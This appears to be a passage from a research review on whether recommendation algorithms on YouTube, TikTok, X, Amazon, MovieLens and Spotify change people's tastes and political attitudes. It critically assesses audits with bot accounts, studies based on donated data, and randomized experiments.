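In a newer study, *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics*, Chandio and Nithyanand (2026) measured changes in people's attitudes directly. They surveyed 1,100 Americans in August 2021 and again a year later, and obtained their YouTube histories for the months between. They asked participants how willing they were to support illegal or violent action on issues such as abortion and immigration. After dropping people with few recorded video views, the researchers compared 52 participants who had become much more extreme with 286 whose attitudes had stayed about the same.

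Over the year, the videos the first group watched contained 6.8% more angry language and 13% more language of grievance than the second group's. But the first group's videos became less angry during the year, while the second group's became angrier. That doesn't fit a simple story in which people become more extreme by watching ever angrier videos. With surveys only at the beginning and end, we can't tell whether attitudes changed before or after viewing did.

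The way the study chose its groups is also a problem. Each participant answered questions about two issues, and the researchers used whichever answer had moved further towards extremism. Someone who moved up a point on abortion and down a point on immigration would count as having moved up a point. Even if nobody's views changed, random variation in people's answers would make the average participant look more extreme and put some people in the "more extreme" group by chance.

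The statistical tests also exaggerate the certainty. The researchers drew thousands of videos from the 52 people's histories and tested the differences as if the draws were independent. Drawing more videos from the same people doesn't make those people more representative of everyone else.

Chandio and Nithyanand then asked whether video makers or viewers changed first. They used a Granger test, which checks whether adding one series' past values improves predictions of another series based on its own past. Among channels popular with the first group, angry videos helped predict angry viewing three days later, and the reverse was also true. News could explain both. For example, if Russia invades Ukraine on a Thursday, channels may cover it that day and viewers may watch the coverage over the weekend. The researchers say the test doesn't establish causation. For each comparison, they reported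 the time lag that gave the strongest result, which makes chance findings more likely.

### Twenty years of book ratings

Rating histories go back further than most viewing records. Rystrøm (2023), in *An Offer you Cannot Refuse*, used 51 million Amazon book ratings from 1998 to 2018 to test a theory about manipulation. The theory is that predictable customers are more profitable, so companies have a reason to make it harder for people to change their preferences.

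He used a measure called Barrier-to-Exit, which Rakova and Chowdhury had proposed in 2019. It starts with a score for how much a user likes a category:

category score = Σ (star rating × how well the book fits the category)

The sum covers the books she rated in a given period. Her score counts as unusually high or low if it is more than two standard deviations from her recent average. A move from unusually high to unusually low counts as a change in preference, and the barrier is the sum of her scores in between. For example, if her thriller score goes from a high of 15 through 8, 7 and 6 to a low of 1, the barrier is 21. If the only score in between is 8, the barrier is 8. The higher barrier is meant to reflect the extra ratings she had to give Amazon before it could tell that she had lost interest.

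Among the roughly 50,000 users whose scores changed in this way, the barrier grew by 1.8% a year after adjusting for how many ratings they gave. Over 20 years, that compounds to about 43% (1.018²⁰ ≈ 1.43). Rystrøm concludes that it became harder for these users to change their preferences, but says he has not found a "smoking gun" for manipulation.

Attributing this trend to Amazon's recommender requires some large assumptions. The data include no recommendations and no comparison group that shopped without them. Rystrøm notes that Amazon probably learns more from purchases and browsing than from ratings, which people post partly to help other shoppers. If a reader stopped buying thrillers, Amazon could detect the change even if she never rated another book. The category score also falls when someone rates fewer thrillers, even if she likes them just as much.

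Only about one user in 300 had a measurable barrier, because the measure requires many ratings and a completed change. If a recommender made it impossible for some people to change, the data would leave them out. The barrier could also have grown because Amazon's catalogue, its customers or their reviewing habits changed over two decades.

Comparing users can help account for changes that affect everyone. Rystrøm describes a study by Nguyen and colleagues (2014), which found that the films people encountered on MovieLens became slightly less varied over time. It also found that the narrowing was smaller for people who followed recommendations. This counts against the idea that recommendations caused the narrowing, although people who follow recommendations may be more adventurous to begin with.

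### What outsiders can now obtain

Some public data has become harder to get since the first YouTube studies. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) recounts that Twitter ended free access for academics in 2023 and that Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public posts, in 2024. *TubeCensus* (2026) had to search two decades of Internet Archive pages to reconstruct how YouTube channels' subscriber numbers grew.

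Researchers can instead ask users to donate their data. European data protection law gives people the right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, and many services let users download an archive. These archives can cover years before a study begins, which addresses part of the problem with the 2020 viewers. They are less useful for measuring exposure, because a list of the videos someone opened on YouTube omits the thumbnails they scrolled past. On an app that plays one video after another, a full list of what played would come closer to a record of exposure if it included the videos the user skipped. Donors are also volunteers, and some may delete embarrassing items before sharing their data.

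Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act also lets researchers vetted by national regulators request internal data from very large platforms, meaning those that at least 10% of the EU population visit each month. The detailed rules took effect on 29 October 2025, according to Agence Europe's *DSA* (2025). Peers's *Digital Services Act* (2026) lists Meta, Google, TikTok and X among the companies the Act covers, and the European Commission added Reddit in August 2026.

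In principle, these rules cover exposure logs. *Delegated Act on Data Access under the DSA* (2025), a law firm's summary, includes "content exposure and engagement history" among the data that researchers can request. Researchers must show that they need the data to study "systemic risks" in the EU, such as threats to elections or to children, so a study of whether a feed makes people like boxing might not qualify. Regulators can also require researchers to work with the data in a secure environment.

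Access has been slow to start. In May 2026 the Commission and national regulators were still meeting platforms to help launch the first requests, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). The law also never defines "data", and Annabell (2026) argues in *Regulating a floating signifier* that platforms take advantage of this by offering aggregated, predefined datasets. The total number of times a platform showed boxing clips in March, for example, would be of little use here, because researchers need to connect what each person saw with what that person chose later.

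With logs of what each user was shown, researchers could check whether recommendations came before or after a new interest. To estimate what those recommendations caused, they would also need the records of random choices described earlier.

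## Automated test accounts

Researchers who can't get a platform's exposure logs can make their own by opening accounts and saving everything the platform shows those accounts. In this research, a sock puppet is an automated account that imitates a user, and an audit is a study that uses such accounts.

A typical audit starts with new accounts. Researchers train each account by having it watch chosen videos, so that the system estimates what the "user" likes. The account then picks further videos by a fixed rule, such as always playing the top recommendation, and the researchers record the recommendations at every step. *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (2025), for example, describes bots that were assigned an interest in gaming, food or both and watched about 500 videos a day.

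Audits capture the recommendations that people ignore, which browsing panels miss. They also let researchers control an account's history. If two groups of accounts differ only in what they watched during training, any systematic difference in their recommendations must come from that. Researchers need several accounts in each group because YouTube's recommendations vary somewhat even between accounts with identical histories.

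A bot has no preferences, so playing hundreds of boxing videos can't make it like boxing more or less. An audit that uses bots therefore measures what the system recommends to an account that behaves in a certain way, not how those recommendations affect a person.

### Accounts that watch one kind of politics

The largest audit of YouTube used 100,000 sock puppets. In *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) had each puppet watch 30 seconds of each of 100 videos with the same political leaning. They estimated a video's slant, from −1 (most left-wing) to +1 (most right-wing), from which politicians and pundits its sharers on Twitter followed. Afterwards, they recorded each puppet's homepage, then had it follow the "up next" recommendation, which YouTube plays automatically, 20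 times in a row.

For puppets that had watched very right-wing videos, the top homepage recommendation was also very right-wing 65.5% of the time, compared with 58.0% for the equivalent match among very left-wing puppets. As the puppets followed successive recommendations, the share of very right-wing videos recommended to the very right-wing puppets rose by 37%, but there was no lasting rise in very left-wing recommendations for the very left-wing puppets. The videos that matched the puppets' leaning hardly became more extreme, with their average slant moving from 0.77 to 0.79 on the right and from −0.75 to −0.79 on the left.

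The researchers also counted recommendations from about 4,150 channels that earlier studies had listed as conspiratorial, extremist or otherwise problematic. These made up 1.2% of recommendations at the first step and 2.5% at the tenth, and 36% of puppets came across at least one. The 36% is consistent with the low rates at each step, since a 2% chance at each of 20 steps would give about a third of the puppets at least one such recommendation. The lists are broad and include the Intellectual Dark Web channels described earlier.

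A preprint of this study, *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues, 2022), concluded that YouTube directs users to "increasingly radical content". The published version reports no meaningful increase in ideological extremity, so anyone citing the study should check which version they have.

### Bots that copy real viewers

Hosseinmardi and colleagues objected that audits like this one don't compare what a puppet watches with what the person it imitates would have chosen for herself. If a puppet that follows every recommendation ends up watching partisan videos, that doesn't show that the recommender made anyone's viewing more partisan, because the person might have chosen even more partisan videos on her own.

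Their 2024 study of "counterfactual bots" tried to supply the comparison. The researchers took the desktop browsing records of 87,988 Americans between October 2021 and December 2022 and extracted thousands of sequences of 120 YouTube videos that one person had watched. They chose 125 of these sequences, 32 from people who watched almost only centrist news and 93 from people who watched a lot of far-right news. Heavy far-right viewing made up about 1% of all the sequences, so a random sample would have contained very little of it.

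For each sequence, four bots logged in to separate accounts and watched the person's first 60 videos. One bot, the control, then watched the person's other 60 videos. The other three each used a different rule to choose 60 videos. One always played the top recommendation in the sidebar, another played a random video from the sidebar, and the third played a random video from the homepage.

All four accounts look the same to YouTube after the first 60 videos. From then on, the control's viewing includes the person's own choices and the other bots' viewing doesn't. The researchers therefore subtract:

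user preference = partisanship of the control's videos − partisanship of a rule-following bot's videos

Suppose videos are scored so that 0 is neutral and higher scores are further right. If the control's videos average 0.16 and those of the bot that plays the top recommendation average 0.10, the gap of 0.06 is the part of the person's partisan viewing that recommendations alone would not have produced. A negative gap would mean that following the recommendations led to more partisan videos than the person chose.

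The gaps were positive on average, with baseline estimates of 0.029 for the top sidebar recommendation, 0.016 for random sidebar videos and 0.047 for the homepage, on a scale where video scores have a standard deviation of 0.08. The gap was small for centrist viewers and grew with the number of far-right videos among the first 60. Each one added 0.002 or 0.003, so 20 of them would widen the gap by 0.04 to 0.06, other things being equal. The gap did not change as the bots watched more videos, which is evidence against a gradual shift in either direction. Results were similar for far-left viewers, and also when the bots for the heaviest far-right viewers subscribed to those viewers' favourite channels.

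They also returned to a finding from their earlier browsing study that people who watch several far-right videos in one session watch more of them later. If YouTube were overreacting to these bursts, bots that had just copied a burst should have received more partisan recommendations, which would narrow the gap. But the gap was generally wider after a burst. The researchers concluded that a burst is a sign that someone's interests have already changed.

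### Why the audits disagree

| Audit of YouTube | History | Rule for choosing | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ribeiro and colleagues | None | Follow five recommendations in a row | How often the trail led from milder channels to extreme ones |
| Haroon and colleagues | 100 videos of one leaning | Play the "up next" video 20 times | Early and late recommendations, and accounts of different leanings |
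| Hosseinmardi and colleagues | 60 videos that a real person watched | Follow one of three rules for 60 videos | What the same person watched next |

An account with no viewing history can't show how YouTube treats a committed partisan, so audits that use untrained accounts may miss some effects of personalization. But an account that has watched only very right-wing videos resembles hardly any real user. The accounts in the 2023 audit were also logged out, and Hosseinmardi and colleagues found in tests that YouTube's recommendations respond differently to viewing history when users are logged out.

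Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of comparison. The very right-wing puppets got a very right-wing top recommendation 65.5% of the time, compared with 24.1% for centrist puppets. Their recommendations were heavily partisan compared with those of the centrist puppets, but moderate compared with their own training videos, which were all very right-wing. Both audits are consistent with a recommender that gives partisans a lot of partisan content, but less than they already watch.

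### Does the gap measure preference?

Hosseinmardi and colleagues infer that, at least since YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019, what people watch mostly reflects what they prefer. Their results are good evidence against the idea that YouTube pushes passive viewers towards the far right. Their broader inference about preferences is weaker, because the control bot copies what a person watched with recommendations on her screen, so it does not show what she would have watched without a recommender.

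Suppose 3 of the 30 videos in a sidebar are far-right. A bot that picks at random will play one of them 10% of the time. A viewer with the same sidebar who always clicks on a far-right video when she sees one will watch nothing else. Subtracting the bot's far-right share from hers attributes the whole difference to her preference. But if the sidebar had contained no far-right videos, she might have watched football. Her viewing depended on both her taste and the recommendations, and comparing her with a bot that has no taste can't show how much she would have changed without them.

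Like the browsing records, these viewing histories may start too late. A large gap can show that someone wants more partisan videos than YouTube offers him, but not whether earlier recommendations gave him that taste.

Bots that follow fixed rules also don't adapt as people do. A curious viewer might click on one slightly more extreme video, enjoy it, and click on two the next day, with the system adjusting to her each time. A bot that always picks the top recommendation can't reproduce this feedback. This design could therefore detect a recommender that pushes everyone in the same direction, but it might miss one that mainly affects people who are easily tempted.

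### How quickly YouTube adjusts to a new interest

The same study includes one of the few direct measurements of system memory. Each bot copied the history of one of 44 far-right viewers for either 30 or 120 videos, then switched to a centrist viewer's history. The researchers recorded what YouTube recommended after each video.

Within about 30 videos of the switch, sidebar recommendations were indistinguishable from those for a centrist viewer, whether the bot had previously watched 30 far-right videos or 120. The homepage started out less partisan but adjusted more slowly. Its average slant became roughly neutral after about 30 videos, but a few far-right videos kept appearing until the recording stopped at 90 videos. Bots that had watched 120 far-right videos also took longer to stop getting them on the homepage.

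For someone who watches five videos a day, 30 videos is six days. If her viewing is still different months later, the effect of her old views on the sidebar is unlikely to be the reason, though their effect on the homepage might be. Both would probably take longer to adjust for a real person than for the bots, which dropped far-right videos completely. Someone who is losing interest may still click on one occasionally and so renew the system's estimate of her interest. The bots also watched several months' worth of videos in two or three days. If YouTube gives old views less weight as time passes, as well as when new views accumulate, the results could be different at normal speed.

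The study also offers some support for a test suggested earlier, in which a company deletes the stored history of a random half of its users. The researchers cleared the watch history of their accounts before reusing them, and the first recommendations afterwards showed no trace of the earlier viewing. Deleting the history seems to remove most of the system's memory, at least on YouTube.

### TikTok during an election

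Short-video apps leave users less to choose, since TikTok's For You page plays one recommended video after another. In *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) audited the page for 27 weeks before the presidential election. Each week, they set up 21 phones with new accounts and false locations in New York, Texas or Georgia. Most accounts spent a day watching up to 400 videos from either Democratic or Republican channels, then six days watching whatever the For You page played. A few Georgia accounts started without the day of partisan videos. The team explains in *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives* that lost connections and TikTok's bot detection ruined many runs, and only 323 of 567 met their standards.

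The accounts received more than 280,000 recommendations. Three language models classified the political content of the 26% that had English transcripts. Republican accounts got about 11.5% more content favourable to their own side than Democratic accounts did, and Democratic accounts got about 7.5% more content favourable to the other side. Most of that difference came from videos that attacked one of the parties. Anti-Democratic videos made up 14.2% of the partisan videos shown to Democratic accounts, while anti-Republican videos made up 5.8% of those shown to Republican accounts.

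The researchers built 48 models of what TikTok would have recommended if it had relied only on public figures such as likes, comments and follower counts. None of them produced a skew as large as the real one. Several causes remain possible, because TikTok also uses data that outsiders can't see, and the channels used for training differed in more than party. Of the 12 Democratic channels, 8 belonged to officeholders, whereas the Republican ones belonged mostly to independent creators, so TikTok may have responded to a taste for independent creators as well as a taste for Republicans.

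Political content jumped after the day of training, then declined over the week but stayed above the level for untrained accounts. So TikTok's estimate of these accounts' interests weakened but did not disappear, even though they watched everything it played. All the accounts were a week old at most, and Ibrahim and colleagues say the audit doesn't measure effects on attitudes.

They did survey 1,008 American TikTok users, and found that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to report that their feeds had shifted towards their own party. But the sample wasn't representative, and the survey covered a period in which Donald Trump won the presidency. Republicans may have seen more good news about their party for that reason alone.

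### Language models that act as users

Newer audits use language models to decide how an account reacts. In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) ran 68 American accounts this way. Each had an assigned topic and, except in one group of four, a side to take on it. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 read each video's description and a transcript of its audio. If the video matched the account's interests, the account watched it to the end, liked it and bookmarked it. Otherwise, it skipped the video after a second or two.

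In September 2025, 32 accounts trained on 25 videos about one contested topic and then spent up to an hour a day on the For You page for 15 days. They also watched and liked any cooking videos that came up. Each topic had eight accounts, and the number of videos they received on it varied enormously:

| Topic | Videos on the topic |
|---|---|
| Climate change | 6 |
| Vaccines | 126 |
| Flat earth | 735 |
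| US politics | 5,117 |

Cooking videos came to dominate the feeds of the accounts simulating an interest in climate change, vaccines or the flat earth, but levelled off at about a quarter of the videos shown to the political accounts. Pecher and colleagues suspect that TikTok suppresses topics prone to misinformation. They point out that hashtags about vaccines and US politics are about equally popular, so popularity alone doesn't explain the difference.

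The accounts' rule probably contributed to the result. The climate accounts could show an interest in climate change only when TikTok offered them a video about it. This happened six times, while they had many chances to show an interest in cooking. A person who cared about the climate could have searched for more videos or followed someone who makes them. The audit shows that TikTok offered these accounts few climate videos, but not that a person interested in the climate would end up watching cooking videos.

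The group of four accounts, which ran in January 2026, trained on both sides of US politics and liked videos from both. Their political recommendations leaned strongly to the left, moving from about −0.7 to −0.8 over nine days on a scale from −1 (all left-leaning) to 1 (all right-leaning). The 2024 audit found the opposite skew, but its accounts had different training and followed a different rule, and the 2026 group had only four accounts. The president had also changed, and videos criticizing the government may have become more common. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025), which tried to repeat earlier audits of the app, warns that such audits' findings are hard to reproduce and may hold only for a short time.

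In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), Morosini, Cen and colleagues audited X. They wrote 14 personas, each with an age, gender, home city, education and political outlook, and created 80 accounts for each. For 24 days from election day in November 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o decided whether each account would like a post, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. The accounts split their time equally between the algorithmic and chronological feeds. X is mostly text, but the method would also work on a video app.

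A classifier rated 3.9% of posts in the chronological feed as toxic and about 5.4% in the algorithmic feed, an overall increase of 39%. The increase was 80% for left-leaning personas, with no clear change for right-leaning ones. Right-leaning posts were 23% more common in the algorithmic feed. Left-leaning posts were 6% less common, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4o had picked the accounts to follow from X's own suggestions, so the chronological feed wasn't a neutral baseline.

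The 80 accounts for each persona followed the same instructions, but some had profiles with a different age, gender or location. This let the researchers test whether X responds to a user's profile independently of her behavior. They found no reliable effect on average. For particular personas, 26 of 252 effects were statistically significant, about twice as many as expected by chance, which suggests that the same profile detail can have different effects for different users.

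Morosini and colleagues argue that GPT-4o doesn't have to imitate people perfectly for this test, because any quirks it has will be the same for every profile. Its quirks matter more for the comparison of feeds. If it likes angry posts more often than a real progressive would, X will show the progressive persona more of them. The researchers also told it to react to at least one post in five, and many people react to fewer.

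These personas' views can't change, however realistic their reactions are. An account told to be progressive is just as progressive after 24 days of right-leaning posts. Researchers could let a persona revise its views as it reads, but its revisions would depend on what the language model had learned about how people change their minds, and only a study of people could show whether that was right.

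## Randomized recommendations of films, music and short videos

To find out whether recommendations change what people like, researchers have to vary the recommendations and see what people then watch, listen to or say they enjoy. Films, podcasts and songs suit these experiments because people choose them often and can easily rate them.

### Noticing a film and learning about it

A recommendation can lead someone to watch a film in at least two ways. It can bring the film to her attention, and it can give her reason to think she would like it. Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, tried to separate these effects on the film site MovieLens between March and October 2021.

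For each user, the researchers took the 750 films she hadn't seen that the site predicted she would rate highest. They ranked these films by predicted rating and divided them into consecutive groups of three. From each group, they randomly assigned one film to a control set, one to an exposure-only set and one to a recommendation set. Only films from the recommendation set could appear in the site's row of eight "top picks". A regular survey showed users the titles and posters of certain films from the exposure-only and recommendation sets, without the site's predictions, and asked what rating they expected to give each film and how sure they were. Films in the control set appeared in neither the top picks nor the survey.

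The three films in a group had nearly the same predicted rating, so if users systematically watched one kind more often, the survey or the recommendation must have caused it. The analysis covered 1,006 users who had all already rated more than 100 films, so they were probably keener on films than most people.

| Set | Films watched |
|---|---|
| Control | 1.2% |
| Exposure only | 1.4% |
| Recommendation | 3.2% |

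Seeing a film in the survey raised the chance of watching it by 0.2 percentage points, and recommending it added another 1.8. These figures use the stricter of two measures of viewing, which was designed to exclude films that people had seen before the experiment. Under the looser measure, which counted any new rating, seeing a film in the survey added 1.1 points and recommending it added another 1.3. The survey may have reminded people to rate films they had watched years ago, which would inflate the 1.1-point figure.

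Aridor and colleagues argue that recommendations work largely by giving people information. Users opened the details pages of 5.7% of recommended films, compared with 1.2% of similar films that appeared only in the survey. But information may not explain all of the 1.8 points, because recommended films also appeared on the homepage, where users could click on them, so they got more exposure as well as an endorsement.

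The survey answers only modestly support the information account. As in the later MovieLens survey, people's expectations predicted what they watched. Each extra star of expected rating went with an increase of about 1 percentage point in the chance of watching a film. On average, recommending a film didn't make users surer about it or bring their expected rating closer to the site's prediction. It did both only for films they had been unsure about. Even at the highest level of uncertainty, the estimated effect of a recommendation was to move the expected rating just 0.055 stars closer to the prediction and reduce uncertainty by 0.017 on a scale from 0 to 1.

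Based on how beliefs related to viewing in the same study, changes that small would raise the chance of watching a film by only 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points. But the survey probably missed the biggest changes, because its follow-up questions covered only films that people still hadn't watched. If someone watched a film straight away because of a recommendation, that film was left out of the comparison.

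Even a large change in beliefs would not be a change in taste. Suppose a film's poster suggests an action film, and a woman learns that it is a slow detective story. She may then want to watch it without liking detective stories any more than before. In the researchers' model, how well each film suits a viewer is fixed from the start, and the viewer only learns more about it.

The experiment also could not easily have detected a general change in taste, because each user had films in all three sets. If a month of recommended thrillers had made someone fonder of thrillers, she would have watched more thrillers from the control set too, and comparing the sets would have hidden much of the change. To detect it, researchers would have to assign different people to different recommendations.

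Recommendations may still have a lasting effect on people's choices by helping them learn about their existing tastes. Users were surer whether they would like a film if it resembled ones they had watched. Someone who watches *John Wick* because the site recommends it may then know better whether she'd like *The Equalizer*. The researchers found no such pattern for films that resembled ones the site had merely recommended. The link between watching films and being surer about similar ones is only a correlation, because people chose what to watch.

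### Personalized podcasts on Spotify

*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment that assigned about 900,000 Spotify users to two groups. One group got podcast recommendations based on the music they listened to, and the other got podcasts popular with people of similar age and background.

Personalization increased podcast listening by about 29%. It also reduced the diversity of what the average person listened to by about 11.5%. Diversity across all users rose by about 6%, meaning that people differed more from one another in what they listened to.

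Like the viewer whose feed added more combat clips, people may have made different choices only because their lists were different, so their tastes didn't necessarily become narrower.

The researchers also found differences in listening from parts of the app that the experiment hadn't changed. These could reflect new interests, but someone who discovers a podcast through a recommendation can also search for it later. The main results, like those of the Netflix experiment on displaced titles, come from the period when the groups had different recommendations, so they can't show whether the groups would still choose differently once their recommendations were the same again.

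### A sleep reminder that kept people up

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* describes an experiment that did follow people after their recommendations returned to normal. It ran on one of China's largest short-video apps from 29 April to 6 May 2022, as part of a campaign to discourage late-night use.

The platform had 28 celebrities record short videos gently telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it added a fixed bonus to these videos' ranking scores for a random 10% of users. The bonus ended once a reminder appeared in a user's feed, so each person got at most one boosted video. The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 who had the normal ranking.

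The campaign backfired. During that week, the first group used the app 14.75% more between 1 and 5 a.m. and 2.18% more overall. Their night use was still 6.9% higher in the week after the campaign and 3.6% higher in the eighth week. Their total use stayed between 0.8% and 1.0% higher for six weeks, although those estimates are imprecise. After that, any difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

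These are intention-to-treat effects, which average over everyone in the treatment group, most of whom never got a reminder. A reminder appeared in the feeds of 18.5% of the treatment group and 2.3% of the comparison group, who could still come across the videos without a boost. If the whole effect came from the extra 16% of people who got a reminder, it increased their night use by about 93%. That is a large effect for one short video in a feed of roughly 400 a day, and the researchers describe the results as unusually large compared with those of other platform experiments.

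### How the recommender might have caused it

Their explanation is that the recommender had underestimated how much some users liked celebrity videos and showed them too few to correct the error. The campaign made it show them one, and it learned from their response.

In their model, a user's taste for celebrity content is θ, a number between 0 and 1. The system sets the share of celebrity content in her feed equal to its estimate of θ. How much she watches rises with the quality of the match:

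match = 1 − (θ − share)²

Suppose θ is 0.5 but the system's estimate is 0.1, which makes the match 0.84. Each week, the system combines its old estimate with new evidence. In an ordinary week, it gets so little evidence about celebrity videos that it gives that evidence a weight of only 10%, and its estimate rises from 0.1 to 0.14. Changing the feed carries a penalty, so the system does it only if the estimate has moved by more than some threshold, say 0.1. The estimate has moved by only 0.04, so the feed stays the same. The researchers call this range of small movements the "inaction zone".

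During the campaign, the evidence is better and gets a weight of 50%, which raises the estimate to 0.3. This crosses the threshold, so the system increases the share of celebrity content to 0.3, and the match improves to 0.96. When the campaign ends, the user keeps the better feed and keeps watching more. Her taste stays at 0.5 throughout, so the lasting increase in watching would be a clear case of system memory.

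The researchers derived five implications from this account and tested each one:

| Implication | Result |
|---|---|
| The boost should affect only people who use the app at night | Among people who never did, 1.9% of the boosted group and 1.8% of the comparison group got a reminder, and their use of the app didn't differ detectably |
| Use should rise during the campaign | Night use rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18% |
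| Use should stay higher afterwards | Night use did for all eight weeks, and total use for six |
| The feed should shift towards related content | Over the next eight weeks, the share of recommendations rose by 3.9% for games and 2.5% for anime, and fell by 2.4% for books |
| The effect should be largest where the system had most to learn | The largest estimates were for people who had previously got a moderate amount of celebrity content |

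The first three results are good evidence that the campaign increased use of the app, but they would look the same if it had changed people's tastes or habits. The last two were meant to help identify the cause.

Celebrity entertainment's share of recommendations rose from 2.03% to about 2.04% in the eight weeks after the campaign, a relative increase of only 0.58%. Games gained far more, which is a little odd if the system had detected a taste for celebrities. The researchers point out that the categories that gained most tended to be those that had previously appeared in the feeds of people who liked celebrity content.

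But the app also uses the time of day to rank videos. If it recommends more games and anime at 2 a.m. than at 2 p.m., people who stay up later will get more of both, even if the system's estimate of their tastes hasn't changed. Comparing the two groups' feeds at the same hour would help separate these explanations.

For the fifth implication, the researchers divided users into fifths according to how much celebrity content the app had recommended to them in the week before the campaign. They then measured how much the campaign changed that share:

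| Celebrity content before the campaign | Relative change in its share |
|---|---|
| Highest fifth | −0.05% |
| Second fifth | +1.13% |
| Middle fifth | +1.71% |
| Fourth fifth | +0.62% |
| Lowest fifth | +0.62% |

They reason that the system already had data on the tastes of the highest fifth and good evidence that the lowest groups weren't interested, so it had the most to learn about the people in between.

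This is weak evidence for the mechanism. None of the estimated effects is statistically significant, and the pattern is weaker among the first 20 videos recommended each day. The figures also come from the week of the campaign, so they don't show what the system did afterwards. And the theory could have explained a different result. If the lowest fifth had shown the largest effect, the researchers could have said that the system had most neglected those people's taste for celebrities.

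### Did the campaign create the taste?

The model assumes that people's tastes stayed the same, so testing that assumption requires other evidence. In nearly every category, people in the campaign group watched a larger share of the videos the app recommended to them, both during the campaign and over the next eight weeks. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* acknowledges that a different mix of categories can't explain this by itself.

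The researchers suggest that the system also got better at choosing videos within each category. This is possible, since someone may watch a larger share of the combat clips she is shown once a feed starts showing her boxing instead of wrestling. But people would also watch a larger share of their recommendations if they had come to like short videos more.

To test whether the reminders had acted as advertisements for celebrity content, the researchers checked whether watch rates rose most in categories related to it. They found no clear relationship (p = 0.23), whereas the relationship for recommendations was strong. This counts against the idea that the campaign gave people a new taste for celebrities in particular. But the test compared only 38 categories, so it could have missed a moderate relationship. It also couldn't detect a more general appetite for watching videos at night.

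The campaign had no detectable effect on how long people watched live streams, which are outside the short-video feed. The researchers take this as evidence that people hadn't become more attached to the app as a whole, though they say they can't fully rule out that they had. Someone could also come to enjoy short videos more without caring about live streams.

Another possibility is that people who stayed up with the app for several nights during the campaign formed a habit of doing so. The researchers reject this because a habit should repeat old viewing patterns, not change the mix of videos. But a habit of opening the app at 2 a.m. would change the mix if the app recommends different videos at that hour. Such a habit would also fit the finding that night use stayed higher for longer than total use, since people may have moved some of their viewing from day to night.

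The length of the effect also doesn't show whether the campaign changed users' tastes or the system learned about tastes they already had. The average user watches about 120 videos a day for at least five seconds each, or more than 6,000 in eight weeks. The system is unlikely to give much weight to one reaction among so many unless later behaviour keeps confirming it. Once the system began to offer more celebrity videos, a user who liked them would keep watching and so confirm its new estimate, whether she had always liked them or had started to during the campaign.

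So the experiment is strong evidence that a brief change in ranking can affect behaviour for weeks, but it doesn't rule out that the campaign created the taste. The platform could have tested this by offering every group the same menu of new celebrity videos a few weeks later and comparing their choices. Deleting the stored histories of a random half of each group would have shown how much of the extra night use depended on those histories.

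### Twenty sessions of electronic music

Researchers can largely avoid the problem of system memory by choosing the recommendations themselves and asking people about their tastes outside any feed. Porcaro and Gómez did this between May and July 2022 with 110 Spotify users from Italy, Spain and Portugal. The participants were aged 18 to 42, listened to music for at least an hour a day and didn't know much about electronic music.

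The study lasted 12 weeks, but people received recommendations only in the middle four. Each weekday, they listened to a three-minute mix of excerpts from four tracks, so the 20 sessions added up to one hour of music. One group heard a different kind of electronic music in each session, while the other heard only trance, a fast and energetic style. People took a final survey four weeks after the recommendations ended.

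One reason to expect such sessions to change people's tastes is the "mere exposure effect", the psychologist Robert Zajonc's proposal that repeated exposure to something can be enough to make people like it more.

The researchers measured openness by asking whether people would be willing to listen to an hour of electronic music once a month, once a fortnight, once a week, twice a week or every day. They scored the answers from 0 (not even once a month) to 5 (every day). They also used an implicit-association test with the names of electronic genres.

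Porcaro and Gómez report that openness increased, but their evidence is weak. The median score was 4 before the sessions, immediately afterwards and at the end of the study. The share of people who scored at least 3 rose from 73% to 86% in the varied group and from 76% to 82% in the trance group. After correction for the number of tests, the p-value for an increase in openness was 0.10 right after the sessions and 0.16 four weeks later, both above the usual threshold of 0.05.

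On the implicit test, the median score moved in the other direction, falling from slightly positive (0.065) to almost neutral (0.008) just after the sessions. It was still close to neutral four weeks later. The researchers interpret this as people letting go of earlier associations, both good and bad. If people were acquiring a taste for the music, we would expect the score to rise. The test was also unstable, with a correlation of only about 0.3 between a person's scores at different times.

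The main limitation is that every participant heard electronic music, so the random assignment only lets us compare varied electronic music with trance. Participants' answers might have changed because they answered the same questionnaire six times and could easily guess what it was about, or because summer was coming and they were going to more parties.

On that comparison, the varied group's openness rose 0.1 points more, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.4 to 0.6. That interval is compatible with no difference or with a fairly noticeable one on a five-point scale. The study was small, and the researchers excluded 16 of the 110 participants for missing too many sessions or questionnaires. Many people also started with high scores, which left little room for an increase.

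Variety had a clearer effect on curiosity. After each session, participants could open a playlist of the full tracks for no extra pay. In a typical session, 15 people in the varied group did so, compared with 9 in the trance group, even though the varied group was slightly smaller. The varied group didn't like the music any more than the trance group did, and some opened playlists after sessions they had disliked, so a platform would have been wrong to treat those clicks as signs of a growing taste.

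Variety also changed what people believed about electronic music. At the start, 79% of the varied group disagreed that it mostly uses acoustic instruments. After the sessions, only about half disagreed, while the trance group's answers hardly changed. As with the films on MovieLens, people had learned something about what was available, but they could learn this without coming to like it more.

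## Experiments that switch a feed's algorithm on or off

The experiments on films, music and short videos changed only part of what people were offered. Other researchers have changed the ranking of people's whole feeds, usually to find out whether the algorithm affects their politics. These researchers mostly measured attitudes and beliefs, though some also recorded whom people chose to follow.

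### Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election

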